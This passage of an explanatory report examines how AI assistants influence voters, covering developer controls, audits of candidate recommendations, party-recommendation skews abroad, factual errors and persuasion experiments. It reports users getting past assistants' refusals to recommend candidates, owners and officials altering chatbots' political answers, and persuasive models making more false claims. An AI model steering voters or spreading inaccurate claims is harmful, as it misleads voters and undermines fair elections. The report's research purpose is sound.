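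Advertising is the newest of these methods. OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT when Erikson wrote in July 2026. She warns that advertisements give a company a reason to steer conversations towards subjects where it can sell them, and that sponsored political content could appear in the answers. Prem and Kshirsagar report that OpenAI bans political advertisements, but they did not test how well any company's policy works. No case of an advertiser changing an assistant's political answers seems to be public.

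### What outsiders can detect

The times in this table are rough estimates from how the systems work.

| Means | Time to change | Users reached | Could an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | Everyone who uses the new model, in any product | A lean shows up in tests, but not its cause |
| Post-training | Days to months | Everyone who uses the retrained model | Repeated tests can show that answers moved |
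| System prompt | Minutes | Everyone who uses that product | Yes, if the company publishes the real prompt |
| Retrieval and sources | Hours, or months for a licensing deal | Everyone whose question sets off a search | Partly, from the links in the answer |
| Refusals | Hours | Everyone who asks the affected question | Easily, by asking it again |
| Personalisation | Hours to weeks | Each user differently | Only with access to many people's accounts |
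| Follow-up questions | Minutes, through the system prompt | People who ask for advice | Only from whole conversations |
| Order, emphasis and length | Minutes, through the system prompt | Everyone who uses that product | Only from large samples of answers |
| Advertising | Hours | Users who see advertisements | The advertisement is visible, but its effect on answers is not |

People noticed Grok's failures because they were grotesque. Detecting subtler changes requires asking the same questions every day and keeping the answers. Cen and colleagues, a team based largely at MIT, did this during the 2024 campaign. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" in front, which made more than 12,000 prompts. They sent most of these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November and collected more than 16 million responses,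 according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

There were too many answers to read, so the researchers turned each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the cosine distance, 1 − u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), between each day's list, u, and the average list for that question over the whole period, v. This distance is 0 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not have changed their answers.

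The answers of several offline models shifted abruptly and did not revert. One shift, on 2 October, coincided with a new version of GPT-4o. Others, on 3 and 24 September, did not coincide with any announcement. The changes were mild. For example, on 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanation of its forecast for Kamala Harris referred to "a net unfavorable rating". A day later, the wording was "the challenges she faces in public perception".

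Developers may not have caused all of this. The shift on 3 September appeared in Claude and GPT models at once, which would be an odd coincidence if two rival companies had made the change independently. The researchers also switched to a new Perplexity model that day, so the shift could have come from their own setup.

Every model also changed its answers depending on what users said about themselves. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive to this and GPT-4 mostly the least, while GPT-4o was particularly sensitive to the user's party. All of these models are now old, and the team tested them through APIs with answers limited to 100 words, so the results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT or Gemini users see today.

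No study of the 2026 campaign seems to have tracked changes on that scale. Innovating for the Public Good has been testing seven chatbots, but for accuracy. NPR reports that it found accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. CITP's two audits used people's real accounts, which makes them more realistic than the MIT study, but two snapshots can't show which day an answer changed.

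### Employees, owners, businesses and governments

A single employee may be able to change these settings without the company as a whole deciding to. If xAI's accounts of February and May 2025 are right, one employee was able to change what Grok told everyone on X about politics, and review did not stop either change. No outsider has confirmed those accounts, and they served the company's interests.

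An owner can intervene directly to change an assistant's answer. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WBUR (2025). The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own causes.

Businesses that build on a model through its API write their own system prompts, so a newspaper or a campaign can give the same model different politics. In the Times test, a version of Grok for businesses that lacked the instructions xAI used on X gave much more neutral answers. The developer still controls how the model is trained and any hidden text like the 1,240 tokens.

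Governments can press a developer for changes. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that X changed Grok in August 2024 after several states complained that it was spreading election misinformation. Governments can also run their own chatbots. The Trump administration launched one on America.gov on 29 September 2026. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that official assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. The next day it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*. It also stopped giving an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance under Trump's budget law.

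The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* concludes that officials had altered the chatbot. The timing makes that likely, but the White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. Reporters also disagreed about what had changed. On 30 September, AFP still got an answer contradicting Trump's claims about inflation, while Daniel Dale of CNN got a refusal. They may have worded the question differently or asked at different times of day.

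## What do assistants say when voters ask whom to choose?

Assistants usually decline if a voter asks whom to choose and says little else. Many will suggest a candidate once the voter explains their views and keeps asking. Researchers have therefore reported that ChatGPT recommends a candidate anywhere from under 1% to 79% of the time, depending on how they asked.

Assistants that refuse often offer to help in another way. Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who spent hours on his ballot with ChatGPT, reminded it that it had once answered a political question with "I can't help you with that". This time, according to NPR, it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could "investigate candidates according to criteria you choose". They went through the Senate race issue by issue. On immigration, ChatGPT gave him a lot of information about the Republican incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito,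 and less about Rachel Fetty Anderson, because it had found less detailed material from her.

### Single questions in people's own accounts

The Princeton audit of 160 ChatGPT users, which ran from 31 October to 3 November, also measured how often ChatGPT told people whom to vote for. A browser extension sent ChatGPT questions about whom to choose in the state's Senate race, each naming one priority, such as the cost of living. The AI judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers, according to Princeton CITP. In the others, ChatGPT typically laid out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user.

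Both recommendations came with memory switched on. In one of CITP's examples, a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's race. The judges scored the answer 0, or neutral, with memory off, but −3, the most pro-Democratic score on their scale, with memory on, when ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. In another example, a Republican asked about Ohio's race and the price of prescription drugs, and memory moved the score from −1.5 to 0. This shift was also towards the user's party, but it made the answer more balanced.

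Such large changes were unusual. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers used that variation as a baseline. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by about 20% more than two answers in the same setting did. With memory on, an answer was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time, but at least a point further away 14% of the time.

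The judges were AI models, one of them from OpenAI, so it helps that the researchers also recorded which candidate each answer listed first, which required no judge. The share of answers to Democratic users that listed the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% when memory was on. The order hardly changed for Republican users.

The team repeated the audit between 11 and 14 November with 167 users, with the extension now asking whom the users should have voted for. Princeton CITP reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%, and that most of these favoured Democrats. In an answer about corporate corruption and the Texas race, ChatGPT called the Democrat, James Talarico, "the closest match to your priorities" and added a table of only his positions. Half of the 34 answers came with memory on and half with it off, so memory doesn't explain the increase.

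At the same time, the share of ChatGPT's answers to voting-advice questions that cited Democracy Works fell from 78% to zero. The average answer to these questions also shrank from 506 words to 377.

OpenAI may have had a rule that applied only before the vote. But the researchers had also changed the questions to the past tense, and a model might answer more freely when nobody can act on the advice any more. They can't tell these explanations apart or show that losing Democracy Works caused ChatGPT to name more candidates. Asking about the 2024 Senate races just before the midterms would have helped, because those questions would have been in the past tense while an election was still coming.

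### Whole conversations

The Yale researchers let people talk to the assistants as they normally would. In October 2026, about 2,500 adults from 35 states with Senate races used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to learn about the election. Most wanted basic information, such as who was running. Others described their priorities and asked the assistant to compare them with the candidates' programmes.

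When users asked whom to choose without giving their own views, only Grok suggested candidates with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The researchers have not yet measured whether the suggestions were accurate or politically slanted.

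Developers' choices probably explain much of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude, since people were asking both for similar help. A voter who wants a candidate's name is about twice as likely to get one from ChatGPT as from Claude. Whether that gives OpenAI more influence depends on what voters do with the name and how far Claude's comparisons lead them to the same choice.

NPR reporters got Claude to name candidates by saying they were in a hurry, then tried the same prompts on Meta AI, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked about New York races while posing as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn concerned about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations. Every assistant declined at first, but all except Gemini listed candidates within two or three prompts. Grok began with "I can't and won't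 tell you whom to vote for" and then offered "a simple, quick list".

Tim Chambers, whose firm tests chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, calls these "leaky refusals", but some of them may not be failures. The reporters had asked for the most left-leaning candidate in each race, and an assistant can answer that without judging who would govern best. A voter in a hurry may still treat such a list as a recommendation, and the reporters had told the assistants they wanted it for that purpose.

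### Why 2 in 576 and 79% can both be right

Suppose a Texan asks ChatGPT whom to vote for and mentions only the cost of living. ChatGPT declines to choose and compares the candidates. She then writes that she supports abortion rights, opposes tariffs and wants stricter rules for big companies, and asks which candidate is closest to her views. ChatGPT names Talarico. The Princeton researchers would have recorded only the first answer and counted no recommendation, while the Yale researchers would have recorded the whole conversation and counted one.

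The answer depends on what the voter reveals as well as how long she persists. Almost every candidate promises to bring down the cost of living, so that priority alone does little to distinguish them. If she shares her views on abortion and tariffs, which divide candidates much more, the assistant can name the closer candidate with less judgement of its own and present the answer as a fact about the voter.

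The two percentages also have different denominators. The Princeton figure includes every answer to a voting-advice question, while the 79% covers only conversations in which users had shared their views. Across all four assistants, 36% of the Yale participants asked for help choosing. If people using ChatGPT asked at that rate, and everyone who asked also shared their views, about 28% of the people using ChatGPT would have received a suggestion.

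Some of the gap could also come from what each team counted as a recommendation. Princeton's judges looked for an explicit one. A looser rule would include an answer that describes both candidates but says one "fits your priorities on most issues". Asharq Al-Awsat doesn't give the Yale team's definition.

The app and the API can also give different answers. In the consumer app, the developer adds a system prompt, search tools and a memory of earlier conversations. Princeton CITP points out that even with memory off, the model often has access to the user's full name and rough location. Through the API, the model gets little of this unless the tester supplies it. The Princeton team used the app. If the Yale team connected its participants through the API, ChatGPT may have lacked some of the app's instructions about elections and recommended candidates more freely.

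This can't be the whole explanation, because voters have got past refusals in the apps too, as Mia Taylor did with Claude in Los Angeles by rephrasing her question. The Princeton figure is the better guide to what people will see if they ask once and leave, while the Yale figure is probably closer for people who really want advice, since they will explain themselves and ask again. The Yale figure is only a rough guide, because participants knew they were in a study about the election and may have pressed more or less than they would at home.

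### Countries with many parties

In a two-party race, it is hard to tell whether an assistant has picked the wrong candidate for a voter. With ten parties and a standard questionnaire, researchers can check whether the assistant picks the party closest to the voter's views. Tests in four countries suggest that assistants often fail to do so, and that they send too many voters to the same few parties.

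The largest test took place in the last week of Japan's snap election in February 2026. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a Stanford researcher describes running the test with Sho Miyazaki. They invented 36,300 voters with different genders, regions and policy views and asked several models to recommend a party to each. Changing one policy stance moved a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for changing gender or region.

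The models' recommendations depended strongly on what voters wanted, but they overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of lower house seats, to left-leaning voters. Three other parties, Centrist Reform, the Social Democrats and Reiwa, had broadly similar positions on the issues in the test. The researchers later repeated the basic experiment with the newest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and again found that left-leaning voters were likely to get the same answer from all four.

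The party's newspaper may be part of the reason. *Akahata* publishes free political coverage every day, while Japan's big newspapers increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI companies. When the researchers asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models recognised the major newspapers and broadcasters but often classed the Communist Party's site as independent journalism. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* states that access to sources drives the results. Free Systems is rightly more cautious about why the models cited the party so often, because citing a party's site doesn't prove that the site caused the recommendation. Repeating the experiment with the same voters and that site blocked would test this more directly.

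Ties could also produce this result. If four parties fit a voter about equally well, an assistant that must name one has to break the tie. If it always picks the same party, that party gets all these votes, even if the assistant has processed every party's programme equally thoroughly. A voting advice application can avoid this by showing the four parties side by side. The assistant's default matters most for voters whose top parties are tied, as it did for the ten people in the town who cared equally about buses and taxes.

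| Election | Voters in the test | Parties named too often | Parties named rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2026 | 36,300 invented profiles | Communist Party, for left-leaning voters | Centrist Reform, Social Democrats, Reiwa |
| Denmark, 2026 | Invented voters built from candidates' answers | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | Conservatives, Venstre, Denmark Democrats |
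| Netherlands, 2025 | Voter positions compared with voting advice applications | PVV, GroenLinks–PvdA | BBB, CDA, SGP, DENK |
| Germany (Atkinson and Saproza) | Views of 6,022 real voters | AfD | Die Linke, BSW |

Researchers in Denmark built fictitious voters from candidates' answers to a newspaper-style questionnaire, so every party whose candidates took part should have had some voters who fitted it well. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that some models still never named the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The models had to rely on what they had learned in training, which might explain their difficulty with the Denmark Democrats, a party founded in 2022, but can't explain why some never chose Venstre first, since it is one of the oldest parties in the country.

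The Danish researchers also had the models answer a political questionnaire. Their answers placed them at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Yet one of the parties they recommended too often was Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. A model's own answers therefore seem a poor guide to which party it will recommend to voters.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority tested chatbots against two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, before the October 2025 election. de León, Votta and colleagues report that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The two were then the largest parties in parliament. Four smaller parties almost never appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs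 perfectly.

The tilts differ by country, favouring the far left in Japan, the far right in Germany, and one party from each side in the Netherlands. In all these tests, recommendations are concentrated on a few parties, a pattern that an American test counting only Democrats and Republicans can't detect. This concentration may matter a great deal to small parties. In Germany, a party generally needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament, and one that assistants hardly ever mention could lose supporters it needs to reach that threshold.

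### Wrong facts

Assistants can also mislead voters by getting facts wrong. In the October test by Innovating for the Public Good, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate.

NPR reported that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the testing ran through the API. That could matter a lot for questions about deadlines, which an assistant needs to look up, but the nonprofit's own comparison of the API with the website counts against the objection.

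Another test also placed Claude well behind ChatGPT's model. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that 89% of GPT-5.5's answers to voting questions were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meta's Muse Spark came last with 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Anthropic had released a newer Sonnet by the midterms, so Claude's score may not reflect the answers its users saw in the last weeks of the campaign.

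Other researchers report far more errors. In May, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The questions, products and months differ, so the gap between 5% and 36% doesn't measure any improvement over the summer. A long answer also gives an assistant more chances to make at least one mistake.

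An answer can mislead voters even if every sentence in it is accurate, and error rates don't capture this. When the Stanford researcher behind Free Systems asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional race in Florida, the model repeated the candidates' own claims about their priorities. It didn't check a claim to care about affordability against the candidate's voting record. Such an answer tells voters little more than the candidates' advertising would.

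Innovating for the Public Good found that the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy websites when a question repeated an opponent's attack on a candidate. All of them commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi when asked who was winning.

### What a forced choice can show

In Convovo's October test, researchers told GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races for Congress and governor. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, IBTimes UK reports. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, but this adds little because those percentages limit agreement to about 11%.

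The prompt contained nothing about the voter, so the answers reflect only the models, their sources and whatever instructions they had. This makes it a good test of which way each model leans by default. The two companies' defaults point in opposite directions across almost the whole country. Party was not the only factor in Grok's choices, since it was more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment.

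A forced choice doesn't measure how strongly a model leans. A model that rated the Democrat 51 out of 100 and the Republican 49 in every race would pick the Democrat every time if it always named the candidate with the higher rating. So would a model that rated them 95 and 5. In an ordinary comparison of the two candidates, the first model's lean might be too small to notice, while the second's could affect every paragraph.

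The Princeton results give some idea of the lean when nobody forces it. Before the election, ChatGPT's answers to voting-advice questions averaged 0.60 points from neutral, in either direction, out of a maximum of 3. On a set of news questions that the team asked in both rounds, the answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democrats. That lean is in the same direction as in Convovo's test but much milder. Some of it may not be slant, since an accurate account of events that went badly for Republicans could also score as leaning towards the Democrats.

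A forced choice also doesn't show how assistants respond when voters state their views. GPT's 97% would almost certainly not hold for people who told it they were conservative. In NPR's test, ChatGPT and Claude recommended candidates who matched the conservative voter's politics, and in Japan, changing one stance changed most recommendations.

OpenAI objected that testing ChatGPT through the API, with a prompt that demands a name, doesn't reflect what people experience in the app, which refuses the same question. This is a fair objection to any claim that ChatGPT routinely tells people to vote for Democrats. It gives little reason to doubt the findings about which candidate ChatGPT chooses when it does name one, because Parikh said the apps' choices largely matched his earlier findings once he got past their refusals.

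Researchers disagree about how much of a model's political lean appears in its ordinary writing. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, argued that tests with fixed options don't resemble typical use. He also examined text that models wrote more freely, comparing its language with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress and assessing its policy proposals and tone towards politicians. Most models leaned left on these measures too. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed studies of models of a similar age and found that open answers were much more balanced than multiple-choice ones. Both findings can be right if forced-choice tests usually show the correct direction of a lean but exaggerate its size.

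Parikh expects the same biases when people ask broader questions, such as which issues matter most in a race, but his study didn't test this. A test closer to ordinary use would run whole conversations in the apps with voters whose views fit both candidates about equally, and record which candidate the assistant's answers favor. None of these audits did that, although these voters' choices depend most on the developer's default.

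## Does talking to an assistant change how people vote?

Talking to an AI model can change whom people say they will vote for. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to argue for one side, as a campaign's chatbot might. Fewer studies have tested assistants with their default settings, and those studies measured opinions and stated preferences, not votes.

### Models that argue for a candidate

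During the 2024 American presidential campaign, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 people to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to be respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to the person's views. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

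*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot moved voters' preferences by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of that shift remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate the chatbot argued for moved more than those who already supported them. Talking about policy persuaded people more than talking about personality.

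A person can move a few points on this scale and still vote the same way, so the researchers also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election took place that day. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's advocate than after talking to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
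|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These differences exaggerate the effect of one conversation, because the two models moved people in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues also compared Americans' answers before and after the conversation. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump model.

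The effects in Canada and Poland were roughly three times as large as in the United States. Americans had known Trump for years, while Carney became leader of the Canadian Liberals only weeks before the election, so a model could tell Canadians more that they didn't already know about him. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since Poilievre had led his party since 2022 and gained just as much. But in a further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits on the 0–100 scale. Assistants may therefore have the most influence in unfamiliar contests, and Anthropic found that users were also most likely to ask Claude for help deciding in those contests.

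The models had less consistent effects on turnout. American supporters of either candidate rated their chance of voting about two points higher after talking to a model that favored their candidate than after talking to one that favored the opponent. At least half had already put their chance at 100%, which left little room for an increase. In Canada, the models had no clear overall effect on either party's supporters. In Poland, only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote.

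### What makes a model persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested which features of a model most affect how persuasive it is. They ran more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

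Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Post-training could matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. This ordinary product update added more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o better at political persuasion.

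Personalisation increased persuasion by less than half a point. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

When models made more claims, they also made more errors. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it was told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% of its claims under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. The researchers estimate that a model with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

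The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. This made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a highly persuasive model without a large developer's help. The campaign would still have to get voters to talk to the model, whereas a company like OpenAI already has many users.

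### AI against human experts

AI models now persuade people more effectively than even highly skilled humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

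The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Participants were bad at spotting errors. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. If voters can't spot errors either, the accuracy of persuasive answers will depend mostly on the people who build and instruct the models.

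When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for voters who consult an assistant a few days before they vote, as many seem to do.

### Assistants left at their defaults

Ordinary assistants usually give voters much more neutral answers than these advocates did. In a 2024 experiment closer to ordinary use, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody had told the models to favour either candidate, yet Joe Biden's lead over Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. If every change was a switch from Trump to Biden, about 2% of participants switched.

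This is about the same as the change produced by the models that openly advocated in Lin's study, which is surprising because these models weren't supposed to argue for anyone. It may be partly chance, but people may also be less guarded with an assistant than with an advocate. All of these models are now obsolete and Biden later left the race, so the result is a reason to repeat the experiment but doesn't tell us how large the effect would be with today's assistants.

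*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people are less guarded when they aren't told a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Its experiment used 60 British policy issues on which AI had earlier proved especially persuasive. Some participants saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. The notice reduced the chatbot's effect by an estimated two points or more on every issue, while a simpler label did little. A voter who asks an ordinary assistant about a candidate gets no such notice, and the company couldn't easily write one, because a slant that came from training may not appear in any instruction.

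In a 2026 study, Daniel Karell and colleagues at Yale examined framing instead of advocacy. They gave 1,912 people summaries of historical events, either written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia, and asked for their opinions. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries left readers with somewhat more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did. The comparison shows that the source affected opinions, but it doesn't show which source was slanted, because Wikipedia's own choice of facts may lean one way.

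Opinions about past events are also weak evidence of how someone will vote. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models influence users' views, has the same limitation because it asks about policies, such as photo identification for voters and a lower corporate tax rate. Someone may come to favour a tax cut and still vote for the candidate who opposes it.

### Chatbots built to inform

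*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot that answered questions about California's November 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot used a small OpenAI model and drew only on the state's official voter guide. The study randomly assigned 1,463 voters to use either the chatbot or the guide itself, and gave each voter one measure, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties.

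BallotBot helped people find details deep in the guide. Its users got 10.6% of the in-depth questions wrong, compared with 24.3% for readers of the guide, and they were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. They also spent 80% longer looking into a question of their own. A week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored the same.

Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. BallotBot users were 8.6 points more likely to say they had voted yes on rent control and 9 points more likely on criminal penalties, with margins of error of about 13 and 12 points. Only 218 and 240 people gave usable answers on these two measures. The study could have missed an effect several times larger than the one Lin found for Harris.

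BallotBot is still a useful model for studying defaults, because both groups had the same underlying information. Any difference in their votes would have come from how the chatbot selected and presented that information. Its answers averaged 96 words, so it left out most of the four or five pages the guide gave each measure.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute compared chatbots with web search. The 2,858 participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, then researched two of the four topics with one tool or the other. On the topics they researched, belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with both tools. This held even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive.

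That can be consistent with the finding that persuasive models make more false claims, because a person can learn the correct answer to a researcher's question and also pick up a mistake on a point the researcher never asked about. A model could also influence a person's vote while making them better informed. For example, it might give a voter six true facts in favour of Adams and one in favour of Brown, and the voter would then know more about both.

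### What voting advice applications do

Voting advice applications have matched millions of people with parties that fit their views, and they have a longer record than AI assistants. In 2021, Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz pooled 22 studies of these applications and found that users were more likely to report voting, and that use was also linked to vote choice. The effects were much weaker in randomised experiments. People who seek out the applications tend to be interested in politics already, so a simple comparison of users with non-users attributes some of the effect of that interest to the software.

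Joëlle Pianzola and colleagues ran a randomised experiment around the Swiss federal election of 2011. Using the application smartvote strengthened people's intention to vote for the party they already liked best and increased the number of parties they would consider.

An assistant could easily have the first effect without the second, because smartvote ranks many parties and an assistant often names just one. The average effect of voting advice applications is also weak evidence of what a slanted assistant would do, because an application may push voters in different directions, with shifts that cancel out in the party totals.

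### From experiments to elections

Most participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so the conversations seem to have held their interest. Still, people who sign up for paid surveys are unusual, and a voter filling out a ballot may ask one question and leave.

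A single answer may still influence a voter. In the same study, some people read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it, and the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. That message argued for one side, so a more balanced answer of the same length would presumably have a much smaller effect.

These studies also rely on people's own reports of how they would vote or had voted. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because part of it remained months later, when participants had little reason to remember what the researchers wanted. But some of those who said they would vote for Harris may have changed their minds or stayed at home.

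Real campaigns also expose voters to rival messages. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and an assistant's influence might likewise shrink once voters have also seen the other side's advertisements, followed the news and talked to friends. It should shrink much more in a presidential race than in a race for county judge, where the assistant's answer may be the only thing the voter reads about the race.

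These experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation or a few, but some people talk to the same assistant every day for months. Small shifts in the same direction could add up over that time, or people's views could stop shifting after the first few conversations.

### Persuaded by reasons, or deferring?

A change in someone's stated vote doesn't show whether the model's reasons convinced them or they deferred to it. Either way, their vote could reflect the developer's choices.

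There is some evidence that the reasons an assistant gives affect how much it persuades people. In Canada, Poilievre's support rose by 7.2 points after conversations with a model that could use facts in his favour, but by only 2.5 points when the model was instructed to avoid facts and evidence. If people were simply deferring to the AI, taking away its evidence should have made less difference. However, the same restriction had no clear effect on support for Carney.

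The link between persuasion and the number of claims is harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that each claim might add some weight, or that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. That last possibility is close to deference, and the experiments can't separate it from the other two.

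These studies also provide little evidence about people who go to an assistant for advice. Lin's participants knew they were talking to an advocate, and few people defer to an advocate for the other side. A voter who asks Claude which judge to choose has picked her own adviser and may want it to tell her how to vote.

Researchers could test for deference by giving undecided voters in an obscure race one of three answers: a candidate's name with no reasons, the same name with accurate reasons, or the other candidate's name with equally accurate reasons. If the name alone changes as many votes as the name with reasons, voters are deferring. If only the answers with reasons change votes, voters are responding to the reasons, but whoever picks the reasons can still sway them toward either candidate.

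### Defaults and real votes

None of these experiments measured how a developer's default affects real votes. The BallotBot experiment came closest because it asked people after the election how they had voted, but it compared a chatbot with the text of a printed guide rather than comparing different defaults.

Ballots are secret, so researchers can't check how individuals voted, though public records in the United States show who turned out. They could instead encourage people in randomly chosen precincts to use a particular assistant and compare the official results with those in other precincts. They would need a very large number of precincts to detect an effect of one or two points among the minority who started using the assistant as a result.

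A developer could test this much more easily. It could give randomly chosen users a different default setting for a few weeks and then ask them how they voted, or it could compare results in precincts where it had changed the setting with results in precincts where it hadn't. But the experiment itself might change who won, and voters would have good reason to object.

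## How much deference would it take to change an election result?

In a close race, very few voters would have to follow an assistant to change who wins. In the example town's mayoral race, Adams would win if about 2% of the electorate voted for Adams solely on an assistant's advice and the other voters preferred Brown by 51% to 49%. Most users probably don't follow an assistant so completely, and an assistant that persuades only a few of them changes far fewer votes.

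### If some voters follow completely

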